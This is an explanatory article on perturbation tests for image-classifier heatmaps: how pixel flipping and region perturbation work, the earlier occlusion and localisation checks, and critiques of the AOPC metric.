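# Pixel-Perturbation Tests of Image Explanations: Their Origins, Their Early Adoption and Their Later Justification

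## What is a perturbation test of an explanation?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "rooster" or "malignant". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. People can't work out why a picture got its label by reading those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions. Much of its work on images produces coloured overlays meant to show which pixels a decision was based on.

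A perturbation test checks such an overlay by removing the pixels it ranks highest, a few at a time, and recording the classifier's score after each removal. A fast fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour. Bach, Binder and colleagues ran the first named version, pixel flipping, on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Region perturbation, which removes patches of colour photographs instead of single pixels, followed the same year. Researchers still use the idea routinely. For example, *MambaLIFT* (2026) proposes an explanation method for a recent type of vision network and compares it with a rival by pixel flipping on 1,000 images.

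### Classifiers, attribution methods and heatmaps

In this test, a classifier is a function f that takes the list of pixel values x in a picture and returns a single number f(x), the score for one class. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes computes 1,000 of these scores and picks the class with the highest. A last step, the softmax, often converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An explanation covers one score on one picture, such as why a particular photograph scored high for "tabby cat", rather than how the network recognizes cats in general.

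An attribution method assigns each input pixel a number for its importance to one of the model's output scores. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours at the pixels' positions in the image. The numbers also rank the pixels, and most perturbation tests use only this ranking.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, compared three kinds of heatmap. A sensitivity heatmap shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, or how strongly the score reacts to a tiny change in that pixel. A deconvolution heatmap is made by sending a signal from the output back to the picture through the network's own filters, discarding negative values along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it among the neurons layer by layer, according to what each one contributed. Because LRP keeps the total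 constant, the pixel values add up to the score f(x), with positive values for evidence in favour of the class and negative values for evidence against it.

These three methods estimate different quantities. As Samek and colleagues point out, a gradient shows what change would make a picture more or less like a car, not what in the picture already counts as a car. So we should expect heatmaps of the same prediction to differ. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5.

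### No answer key

Several heatmaps of the same prediction can't be scored against a correct one, because nobody can label heatmaps the way people label photographs to test classifiers. As Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) observe in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, an expert could write down the correct heatmap only by understanding how the network decides, and would then not need the heatmap.

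Comparing a heatmap with the outline of the object in the picture is not a reliable way to judge it. Bach and colleagues rejected this comparison for their digits because a 3 differs from an 8 partly in the blank paper on the left, where an 8 would have ink. A heatmap that marks those blank pixels may be exactly right even though they lie outside the digit. Context can also help a network, as when a stretch of sky helps it recognise a photograph of an aeroplane on the ground. If the network relied on the sky, a heatmap that matched the aeroplane's outline perfectly could still be wrong.

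Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the terms the field now uses for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. They write about language processing, but the argument applies equally to images. People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but they can't judge its faithfulness that way, and measuring whether the explanation improves their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, and their results would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

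In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a breast MRI classifier. On one malignant scan, the heatmaps from Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method) and HiResCAM (a variant intended to be more faithful) both covered the lesion, but Grad-CAM's was more diffuse. They then removed parts of each test scan in the order that each method gave. The area under the confidence curve, which is roughly the classifier's average confidence during removal, was 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random order. A lower area is better, so Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM despite its more diffuse heatmap on that scan. This is only one classifier, with an accuracy of just 0.57, but the result shows that two heatmaps can both look plausible and still differ considerably under test.

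### The procedure

A perturbation test gets around the missing key by treating the heatmap as a prediction about the classifier. If these pixels carry the score, then taking them away should destroy it, and the classifier is there to be queried as often as anyone likes. The steps are these:

1. Compute the heatmap for one picture and one class, and sort the pixels from the highest value to the lowest.
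2. Record the classifier's score for the intact picture.
3. Overwrite the top pixel with a replacement value, such as zero, grey or random noise.
4. Put the altered picture through the same classifier and record the new score.
5. Overwrite the next pixel, leave the earlier ones overwritten, and record again. Carry on down the ranking.
6. Plot the scores as a curve, reduce the curve to one number, and average that number over many pictures.
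7. Do it all again with the pixels in random order.

Step 3 needs a replacement value because a network with a fixed number of inputs cannot process an image with missing pixels. "Removing" a pixel therefore always means replacing its value with another.

The test supports a heatmap only if the score falls faster than it would under random removal, because any classifier's score tends to fall once enough of the picture is gone, whatever the order. Testers also remove pixels in the reverse order, starting with the least relevant. The two orders are usually abbreviated as MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first). According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), the score curve should drop fastest under MoRF and slowest under LeRF. The curve for a random order should lie somewhere between the two.

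A large part of the test's appeal is that it requires neither human judgment nor the correct label, since the tester can follow the score of whichever class the network predicted. But the result is still indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Perturbation tests assume, for example, that the classifier still behaves sensibly on a half-erased image, which may be off-manifold, or unlike any image in the training data.

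### A worked example

Take a "picture" of three pixels, a, b and c, and a classifier with the score

f = 3a + 2b + c.

All three pixels have the value 1, so the score is 6. The replacement value is 0. Removing a therefore costs 3 points, removing b costs 2 and removing c costs 1. The table gives the scores for every possible order of removal, along with the average fall: the drop below 6 at each of the four readings, including the first, where it is zero, added up and divided by four. (The average fall is the toy version of AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve.)

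| Order of removal | Scores | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.5 |
| a, c, b | 6, 3, 2, 0 | 3.25 |
| b, a, c | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 3.25 |
| b, c, a | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| c, a, b | 6, 5, 2, 0 | 2.75 |
| c, b, a | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 2.5 |

The mean score over all six orders is 3, which is what a random heatmap would get on average. A heatmap that ranks the pixels correctly scores 3.5, and one that ranks them in exactly the reverse order scores 2.5. Every curve starts at 6 and ends at 0, so the scores differ only because of the points in between. The test uses the ranking of the pixels but not the size of their values, so a heatmap with the values 100, 2 and 1 gets the same 3.5 as one with the values 3, 2 and 1.

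If pixel a is instead faint, with the value 0.1, and the other pixels stay the same, the score is 3.3 and a contributes only 0.3 of it. The gradient hasn't changed, so the score is still three times as sensitive to a as to c, and a sensitivity heatmap still puts a first. Removing the pixels in the order a, b, c now gives an average fall of 1.475, compared with 1.65 for a random order and 2.075 for the best order (b, c, a). The sensitivity heatmap does worse than a random order even though it contains no error, because it ranks pixels by how much the score would react to a small change in each, whereas the test measures how much the score falls when they are removed.

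Because f is a plain sum, each pixel in the example has a fixed share of the score, whatever has happened to the others, and there is a correct answer. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues show that several attribution methods, including the simplest form of LRP, all return the same shares for such a function when the replacement value is zero. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the independence of pixels as an assumption behind removal tests in general, though they do not necessarily endorse it. In a real network pixels interact, so the change in score from removing one depends on which others have already been removed.

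### What the procedure leaves open

Two people can follow the seven steps exactly and still run different tests. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, count at least three settings, and often more, that the user of a faithfulness measure has to choose. Nobody can say which setting is correct because there is no true heatmap to compare against, so researchers mostly rely on their own judgement and earlier papers.

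The choice of what replaces a pixel can probably cause the most problems. In the toy example, a replacement value of 1 would leave the score at 6, much as painting black over a black background changes nothing. Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a grey box may hide a flower well but not a grey road or the fur of a koala. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored three attribution methods on handwritten digits, with lower scores being better. When they replaced pixels with random noise, a gradient heatmap came first (20.23) and LRP last (25.19). When they used blur, LRP came first (19.31). For this reason, *MambaLIFT* fixes mean colour as its main replacement in advance and then repeats the comparison with blur.

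The tester must also choose how many pixels to remove at once. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and removing them one at a time takes as many runs of the network. Removing single pixels also risks adversarial effects, where a change too small for a person to notice has a disproportionately large effect on the network's output. Removing more pixels at each step takes fewer runs but gives a coarser curve, which makes it harder to tell two methods apart.

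The tester must also decide which output to measure. The raw score reflects the evidence for one class, while the softmax probability also depends on the rival classes. Some testers record accuracy, or whether the network still gives the right label, but *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that this can mislead even for a linear classifier. In the toy example, suppose a rival class has the score 3a + 2, which is 5 on the intact picture. Removing a lowers both scores by 3, so the label stays the same. Removing b lowers the original class's score to 4 but leaves the rival's at 5, so the label changes. A test based on accuracy would therefore favour a heatmap that ranks b first, although a contributes more to the score that the heatmap was meant to explain.

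How far the removal continues matters because the end of the curve reveals little about the top of the ranking. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied at 0.336 when removal ran to the end. Over the first 30% of the steps, Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against Grad-CAM's 0.117.

The last step is to summarize the curve. Most testers compute the area under it. A small area indicates a good explanation if the most relevant pixels are removed first, but a bad one if they are removed last. *MambaLIFT* uses the difference between the areas for these two orders. Another option is to correlate the change in output at each step with the total attribution of the pixels removed, so that the result depends on the sizes of the heatmap values as well as their order. Deletion and insertion, a widely used pair of tests from 2018, report the areas for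 removing pixels from a picture and for adding them to an empty or blurred one.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) show how much the settings can differ in practice. The table compares them with region perturbation from 2015.

| | Samek and colleagues, 2015 | *Playing the network backward* | *What Pixels Are Enough?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Random values | Mean of the image | Mean of each colour channel |
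| Removed per step | A patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 1,568 pixels | About 0.7% of the pixels |
| Output | Score of the predicted class | Class score | Softmax probability of the target class |
| Extent of the curve | First 100 patches (15.7% of the image) | First 5% or 20% | Up to 90% of the pixels |
| Order and summary | Most relevant first, area over the curve | Most relevant first, area under the curve | Least relevant first, area under the curve |

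## How were heatmaps checked before 2015?

Before 2015, researchers who proposed a heatmap method mostly printed examples and let readers judge them. Some also measured how well a heatmap located the labelled object. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of photographs to confirm what their visualisations showed. None of these checks removed pixels in the order a heatmap ranked them.

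### Judging by eye

Sensitivity heatmaps for deep networks come from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their aim was to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for one class. They began with a linear classifier, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight in w shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score is approximately linear, and the weights are the derivatives of the score:

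S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

In a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the heatmap shows the largest absolute value.

Simonyan and colleagues already had a ranking of pixels, but they didn't alter any pixels to test the ranking. They displayed heatmaps for randomly selected test images and remarked that one could expect the high values to fall on the object. Random selection guards against showing only the successes, but readers still have to decide whether a heatmap looks sensible.

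The deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus visualises what activates a feature map, the grid of responses that one learned filter produces across an image. The method keeps one strong response, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and sends the signal back through the network to the pixels. The result resembles a fragment of the photograph, such as a dog's face.

Zeiler and Fergus chose at least one detail of their deconvolution method by eye, the rule that discards negative values on the backward pass. In a footnote to the version published in 2014, they mention that they also tried zeroing the positions that the network had zeroed on the forward pass, and that the pictures were much less clear. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution and the gradient differ essentially in which of these rules they use. At this point, therefore, the choice between two of the methods that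 Samek and colleagues later compared rested on which pictures looked better.

Zeiler and Fergus also found a practical use for their visualisations. When they visualised the first two layers of the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, they saw artefacts that they blamed on its large filters and coarse sampling. They switched to smaller filters and finer sampling, and the share of validation images for which a single network's top five guesses didn't include the right label fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. This is good evidence that the visualisations were useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that any particular one was faithful.

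A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made judgement by eye more systematic. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit in the network, paid online workers looked at the 60 image segments that activated it most strongly, named their common theme and marked the segments that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their segments. These percentages measure how alike the segments look to people, so workers would probably still write "lamp" for a unit that responds to a texture most lamps share.

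### Locating the labelled object

Simonyan and colleagues also entered their heatmaps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a program has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their network had learned from labels alone, without any boxes. They turned each heatmap into a box as follows:

1. Take the top 5% of pixels in the heatmap as a sample of the object's colours, and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's.
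2. Use these samples to divide the whole picture into object and background with GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm.
3. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes. The error on the test set was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. Their own entry from the year before, also trained with full supervision, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

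This was a respectable result for a method trained without bounding boxes, but it is hard to say how much the heatmaps contributed to it. The network's top five guesses missed the right class on 17.7% of the validation images, and no heatmap could have corrected those errors. The method used GraphCut because a heatmap may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. If a network recognises dogs by their faces, a heatmap that marks only the face is correct, yet the segmentation step adds the rest of the dog. A box around the object is a doubtful standard for heatmaps anyway, as Bach and colleagues argued for their digits. Simonyan and colleagues also didn't put a second kind of heatmap through the same steps, so the 46.4% can't be used to rank heatmap methods.

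### Zeiler and Fergus's grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network that labels a photograph correctly has found the object or is relying on its surroundings. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network on the result, moved the square and ran the network again, until the square had been all over the picture. At each position they recorded three things:

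- the probability of the correct class
- the label with the highest probability
- the total activity of one feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, namely the one that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

Plotting each of these at the positions of the square gives a map of the photograph. The map of class probabilities is itself an attribution method, now usually called occlusion. It needs no gradients or access to the network's internals.

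Zeiler and Fergus showed results for three photographs. In one, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. The last photograph shows an Afghan hound and several other objects, and the class probability depended on the dog. As the square moved across that photograph, the top labels included "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "neck brace". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects, not just using the scene around them.

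They used the feature map's activity to check the deconvolution pictures. For the Pomeranian, the deconvolution picture showed the dog's face, and the feature map's activity fell when the square covered the face. They took this as proof that the picture showed what stimulated the feature map, and said that it also validated the paper's other visualisations. This is an early case in computer vision of altering pixels to check an explanation from another method.

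Three photographs are thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the paper shows the results as coloured maps with no summary score. Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size of the square, although a larger square hides more of the image at once and makes the map coarser. They also tested feature maps only in layer 5, but considered their visualisations of earlier layers validated too.

The check also concerns the feature map, which may have little to do with the label. In the car photograph, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the Afghan hound photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that this happens because the classifier uses many feature maps. So in two of the three examples, a deconvolution picture that passed the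 check would have misled anyone who read it as an explanation of the label.

Sliding a square over a picture also differs from a perturbation test because each part of the picture reappears when the square moves on. This matters when the same evidence is present twice. Suppose a score is the larger of two pixel values, a and b, both equal to 1, and covering a pixel sets its value to 0. Covering either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter. If a test keeps a covered while covering b, the score falls to 0.

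The 2013 version of the paper has another masking experiment, and this one produces a score. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part in each, for example the left eye. For each photograph they noted which of the network's internal features went up and which went down. They then counted how often these directions disagreed between one dog and another, so a low score means that hiding the part had a consistent effect. In layer 5 the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. By layer 7 most of the difference had gone (0.068 to 0.069, compared with 0.073). The experiment used masking, a random baseline and a single score, but it tested whether the network matches up parts of different dogs and didn't involve a heatmap.

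Zeiler and Fergus left this experiment out of the 2014 version and relied more on the grey-square test. They now conceded that a deconvolution picture shows only one activation, not the joint activity of a layer, but defended its accuracy by pointing out that activity dropped when the square covered part of the image.

### Removing parts of a scene until the label changes

Zhou and colleagues divided a correctly classified picture of a scene into segments and removed them one at a time. At each step, they tried removing each remaining segment, then deleted the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct class the least. They repeated this until the network misclassified the scene. What remained just before that point was roughly the least the network needed to recognise the scene.

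In the first version of the experiment, an algorithm divided each photograph into segments. The parts that remained tended to contain objects that helped identify the scene, such as the bed in a bedroom, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in which people had outlined and named every object. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstores, paintings in 81% of the art galleries and carousels in 75% of the amusement parks.

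This closely resembles removing the least relevant pixels first, as in a LeRF test, but the order doesn't come from a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues found it by testing every remaining segment on the classifier before each deletion, so a picture with 50 segments could take up to 1,275 trials. They wanted to learn what the network had picked up about scenes, not to judge an explanation. Always deleting the segment that lowers the classifier's score least can miss a smaller set of segments that would have been enough, and they describe the result only as approximately minimal.

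They credit the idea to research on vision in people and animals. Psychologists had long removed information from pictures to find out what people need to recognise an object. The neuroscientist Keiji Tanaka had similarly simplified images to learn what cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, respond to.

The same paper also uses occlusion to measure how much of an image each unit responds to. Zhou and colleagues placed random patches of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in each image and recorded how much the unit's activity changed. In the last pooling layer, the region that affected a unit was on average 72 pixels wide, although the network's architecture would allow 195.

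### Older relatives in statistics and machine learning

Statisticians were measuring importance by disturbing the input well before deep networks became popular. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and a way to measure how much it depends on each variable. The method shuffles one variable's values among examples that a tree did not see in training, then takes the rise in the error rate as that variable's importance. It gives one figure per variable for a whole dataset, so it can't explain a single prediction.

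In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a method that explains single predictions by omitting one feature value at a time. A feature's contribution is the model's prediction with every value in place, minus its average prediction when that feature takes other values. Applied to pixels, this would be close to Zeiler and Fergus's class-probability map, but it would average over many replacement values instead of using one shade of grey.

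Both methods use perturbation to produce an explanation. Neither was a way of scoring explanations that came from somewhere else.

### What the authors of 2015 cited

The 2015 tests, pixel flipping and region perturbation, resemble all of this work, but the reference lists don't support the idea that they were derived from Breiman's shuffling of variables.

| Earlier work | What Bach and colleagues cite it for | What Samek and colleagues cite it for |
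|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | Gradient heatmaps | Gradient heatmaps, as a method to compare |
| Zeiler and Fergus | Deconvolution | Deconvolution, as a method to compare |
| Zhou and colleagues | No citation | The choice of test images |
| Breiman | No citation | No citation |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko | No citation | No citation |

Earlier work had a documented influence on which methods the 2015 papers tested, since they used two heatmap methods from 2013 as rivals to LRP. No influence on the test itself is documented, though it resembles earlier experiments. Both groups very likely knew the grey-square experiment, because they cite the paper that contains it, but Samek and colleagues don't mention the experiment, and Bach and colleagues leave it out of their review of earlier work. Samek and colleagues also cite Zhou's paper without mentioning its removal experiment.

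The nearest thing to a documented source is in ecology. Bach and colleagues cite two surveys, from 2003 and 2004, of ways to measure the importance of input variables in neural networks. They name perturbation analysis as one of these ways, but not as a way to judge a heatmap. The 2004 survey, by Julian Olden and colleagues, compared importance measures on simulated data, where the researchers knew which variables mattered because they had built the data.

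Samek and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. This claim is a little too strong, given the grey square and the ecologists' simulations, but it is fair if it means comparing heatmap methods on real photographs. At the end of 2014 there was no agreed way to tell whether a gradient or a deconvolution heatmap better explained why a network classified an image as a Pomeranian. Simonyan and colleagues had worked out where the two calculations differ, and Zeiler and Fergus had preferred the clearer pictures. Deciding between the methods required a procedure that took only the ranking of pixels from each and returned one number for comparison.

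## What did the two papers of 2015 do and claim?

Bach and colleagues published a procedure of this kind in *PLOS ONE* in July 2015, as a small part of a long paper about LRP. They called it a "semi-quantitative" analysis of LRP's heatmaps. Two months later, five of the six authors made the test the main subject of a second paper, by Samek and colleagues. They adapted it to colour photographs and used it to rank LRP against the two heatmap methods from 2013.

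### Pixel flipping on digits

Many different heatmaps satisfy LRP's requirement that the total stay constant, and some are misleading. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier and a rule that divides the score among the pixels in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The shares add up to the score, but when the score is positive, every pixel seems to support the label, even those that count against it.

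For neural networks they therefore proposed more specific rules. Suppose neuron k has relevance Rₖ, and neuron i feeds it the amount zᵢₖ, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection. In the simplest rule, i receives from k the relevance

Rₖ · zᵢₖ / (sum of all the amounts fed to k).

If k has relevance 3 and its two inputs are 4 and −1, the inputs receive 4 and −1, but if the inputs are 4 and −3.9, they receive 120 and −117, because the denominator is only 0.1. A second version of the rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. This keeps the values from becoming extremely large, but some relevance is lost between layers. For the digits, Bach and colleagues used the rule without ε.

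Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units and labelled 99.2% of the digits correctly. They scaled the pixels to run from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so that multiplying a pixel by −1 turned black into white and white into black. This works for digits because nearly all the pixels are close to black or white. A flip would hardly change a mid-grey pixel, whose value is near 0.

Most of the experiments used threes and fours. The test set held 1,011 threes and 983 fours, and Bach and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over them.

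They began by flipping the blank pixels outside the digit that had the highest positive values. The score for the correct class fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. The blank pixels beside a 3 therefore mattered to this network, which supports their decision not to judge heatmaps by the outline of the digit.

Next they flipped the highest-scoring pixels wherever they lay, and the score again fell sharply. Then they started with the pixels whose values were closest to zero, and the score fell very slowly. Bach and colleagues take this difference as evidence that LRP can tell important pixels from unimportant ones. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because the corners of the picture are blank for almost any digit, so a heatmap that marked only the middle would probably produce a difference too.

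They also tested negative values. For each 3 they computed the heatmap for the wrong class, 8, and flipped the most negative pixels first, which removes the evidence against an 8. They did the same to the fours with the class 9. In both cases the score for the true class fell sharply. After enough flipping the network labelled the threes as eights, but the fours never became clear nines. Bach and colleagues describe the result as "a noisy blob on top of a stick", and the score for 9 rose only moderately.

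Finally, they averaged over all ten digits and compared the score for the true class with the highest score among the wrong ones. Flipping the top pixels first made the true class lose its lead, while flipping the near-zero pixels first lowered its score much more slowly. Only this experiment included a random order. They plotted it next to the near-zero order rather than the top-first order and didn't discuss it in the text, although the comparison with random removal later became essential to the test.

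They illustrated the process with individual digits, flipping 1% of the pixels at a time (about 8 of 784) until the label changed. Two sevens ended up with different labels from each other, as did two eights. When evidence for one class disappears, the next predicted class depends on the handwriting.

### How much the digits could show

Flipping pixels suits LRP particularly well. In a linear classifier, a pixel with value v and weight w contributes wv to the score, and wv is also its LRP value, apart from a constant share of any bias term. Flipping the pixel changes its contribution to −wv, so the score falls by 2wv. Ranking the pixels by LRP therefore gives the steepest possible curve. A deep network isn't linear, so this doesn't guarantee a good result for LRP on the digits, but it did make one likely.

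Bach and colleagues acknowledged a "mild bias" in favour of their method for other reasons. A network can learn digits well, which makes its heatmaps informative, and the features it uses to recognise them are probably closer to the ones people use than they would be for photographs. Bach and colleagues also doubted that the procedure would work on photographs unchanged. When they warned about grey boxes, they suggested that each category might need its own mask.

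Bach and colleagues had trained the network on digits with 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white regardless of the digit. The network was therefore used to scattered wrong pixels, which may also partly explain why its score held up when they flipped the near-zero pixels.

In their discussion, they call pixel flipping "a starting point" and hope that future work will lead to a universal measure. They also claim that it can distinguish between two heatmap methods whose results look equally good to a person. Their flipping experiments did not test this claim, because all the heatmaps came from LRP, and only the second paper compared different methods.

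### From single pixels to patches

Photographs have no good equivalent of the flip. Inverting the colours of a patch, for example, would leave its edges and much of its texture in place. Samek and colleagues replaced the flip with a general function g, which removes the information from one pixel or patch by filling it with noise, blurring it or altering it in some other way. They call the procedure region perturbation.

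They treat a heatmap as an ordered list of locations r₁, r₂, …, r_L, with the most relevant first. If x₀ is the intact picture and xₖ is the picture after k steps, the MoRF sequence is

x₀ = x

xₖ = g(xₖ₋₁, rₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, L.

The order of the patches comes from a heatmap of the intact picture and doesn't change as the patches disappear, though Samek and colleagues call the procedure greedy. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the 81 pixel values in a 9 by 9 patch into one score.

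They summarise the sequence with the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)] ⟩, with the sum running from k = 0 to L.

The difference f(x₀) − f(xₖ) is how far the score has fallen after k steps. Adding up these falls and dividing by L + 1, the number of readings, gives the average fall, as in the three-pixel example. The angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures in the dataset.

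A larger AOPC means the score drops faster. Patches near the top of the list influence the AOPC most, because a fall in the score affects every later reading unless the score recovers. With 100 steps, a fall caused by the first patch counts in 100 of the 101 readings, while one caused by the last patch counts in only one. This suited Samek and colleagues, who wanted to compare highly relevant regions and didn't care how a heatmap ordered the rest.

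AOPC measures the absolute fall in the score, not the fall as a fraction of the original score, so pictures with high scores can dominate the average. A picture whose score drops from 20 to 10 adds ten times as much as one whose score drops from 2 to 1 over the same steps.

### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues filled each patch with random values from a uniform distribution, in which every pixel value is equally likely. A patch of 9 by 9 pixels covered 0.157% of a picture. They replaced the first 100 patches, or 15.7% of the picture, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

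They took 5,040 pictures from each of three collections:

- ILSVRC2012, the photographs of objects from the 2012 ImageNet challenge
- MIT Places, a collection of photographs of scenes
- SUN397, another collection of scenes, which Zhou and colleagues had also used.

One network labelled the ImageNet pictures, and another, trained on MIT Places, labelled both sets of scenes. Samek and colleagues used both networks as other researchers had published them. Both had the same architecture, so the results on the three datasets provide little evidence of how the methods would compare on a different kind of network.

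Testing one heatmap method on one dataset this way requires about five million runs of the network (5,040 pictures, 100 steps and ten repeats). Two such tests took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Samek and colleagues say they stopped at 5,040 pictures because of the amount of computation required.

Samek and colleagues tested two versions each of the sensitivity and deconvolution heatmaps, which combined the three colour channels differently. They tested three versions of LRP. Two used the rule with ε, set to 0.01 and to 100. The third divided relevance separately among the positive and the negative inputs, multiplying the positive shares by 2 and the negative shares by −1. All these settings came from the July paper and weren't tuned for the test.

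LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than a random order. Samek and colleagues plot each method's advantage over the random order as curves but give no table of AOPC values. They repeated the evaluation with dropout (a training technique that disables random units) switched on, and the results were qualitatively the same.

All the methods beat random by more on the ImageNet pictures than on the scenes. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even random patches are likely to hit some. In a photograph of a single object, much of the background doesn't matter. If they are right, the size of AOPC depends on the kind of picture as well as on the heatmap, so values from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

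### Sensitivity heatmaps on SUN397

The sensitivity heatmaps were clearly better than a random order on MIT Places, at least for the first steps. Strangely, they were worse than random on SUN397, although the network was the same.

Samek and colleagues blame the difference between the two collections. The network was trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 pictures were off the manifold of its training data. A gradient describes how the score varies very close to a picture, and these variations might mean little in a region that training hadn't covered. They argue that LRP and deconvolution take more of the whole picture into account and so are less affected.

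This could be true, but they offered it after seeing the result and didn't test it. They could have trained a network on SUN397, for example, and checked whether its sensitivity heatmaps then beat a random order. The explanation also raises a problem for their own test. If a gradient is unreliable on an ordinary photograph of a room because the photograph comes from another collection, a score is hardly more trustworthy on a photograph with 100 patches of coloured static. The preprint uses off-manifold behaviour to explain why a heatmap failed, but doesn't discuss how that behaviour affects the curves.

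They also argue more generally that sensitivity heatmaps do poorly because a gradient doesn't measure the evidence already in the picture. The journal version illustrates this with a photograph of a scooter. The sensitivity heatmap gives high values to the empty street because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the score for "scooter". Those values are correct as a measure of sensitivity, but covering the street removes little evidence of a scooter. This argument explains why sensitivity heatmaps might do badly in general, but not why they did so much worse on SUN397 than on MIT Places.

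### Two further comparisons

Samek and colleagues checked the ranking against a second criterion, the complexity of the heatmap. They thought a good heatmap should mark only the relevant regions, which would make it less noisy and easier to compress. The LRP heatmaps for SUN397 averaged 154 kilobytes as PNG files, compared with 166 for deconvolution and 183 for sensitivity. The order was the same on the other datasets and for JPEG files.

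This agreement adds little support to the test, because file size measures how tidy a heatmap is, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A blank heatmap would make the smallest file, and explaining a network that used evidence from all over a scene would require a complicated heatmap.

The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Samek and colleagues computed AOPC at different stages of a network's training and found that it rose and fell with the network's performance. They suggest that better networks produce more meaningful heatmaps, so AOPC could help to judge a network without labelled test pictures. A simpler possible explanation is that training usually raises the score of the predicted class, and a higher score can fall further, so AOPC could increase even if the heatmaps ranked the pixels no better than before. Dividing each fall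 by the original score would have helped to separate the two explanations. Samek and colleagues present the result only as first evidence and leave a thorough study to future work.

### The assumption about relevance

The test needs a link between a falling score and the relevance of the removed pixels. Samek and colleagues state this link as an assumption when they explain why they chose uniform noise. They consider a region highly relevant if replacing its information "in *arbitrary* ways" lowers the score, and they don't want to limit the analysis to highly specialised ways of removing information.

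The assumption defines a region as relevant if replacing it lowers the score, so a heatmap that predicts these drops well is good by definition. Samek and colleagues don't derive this definition from anything more basic, such as an account of what it means for a classifier to use a pixel, or prove that a heatmap with a higher AOPC is more faithful. A reader who defines relevance differently, for example by using the definition behind the sensitivity method, has no reason to accept the ranking.

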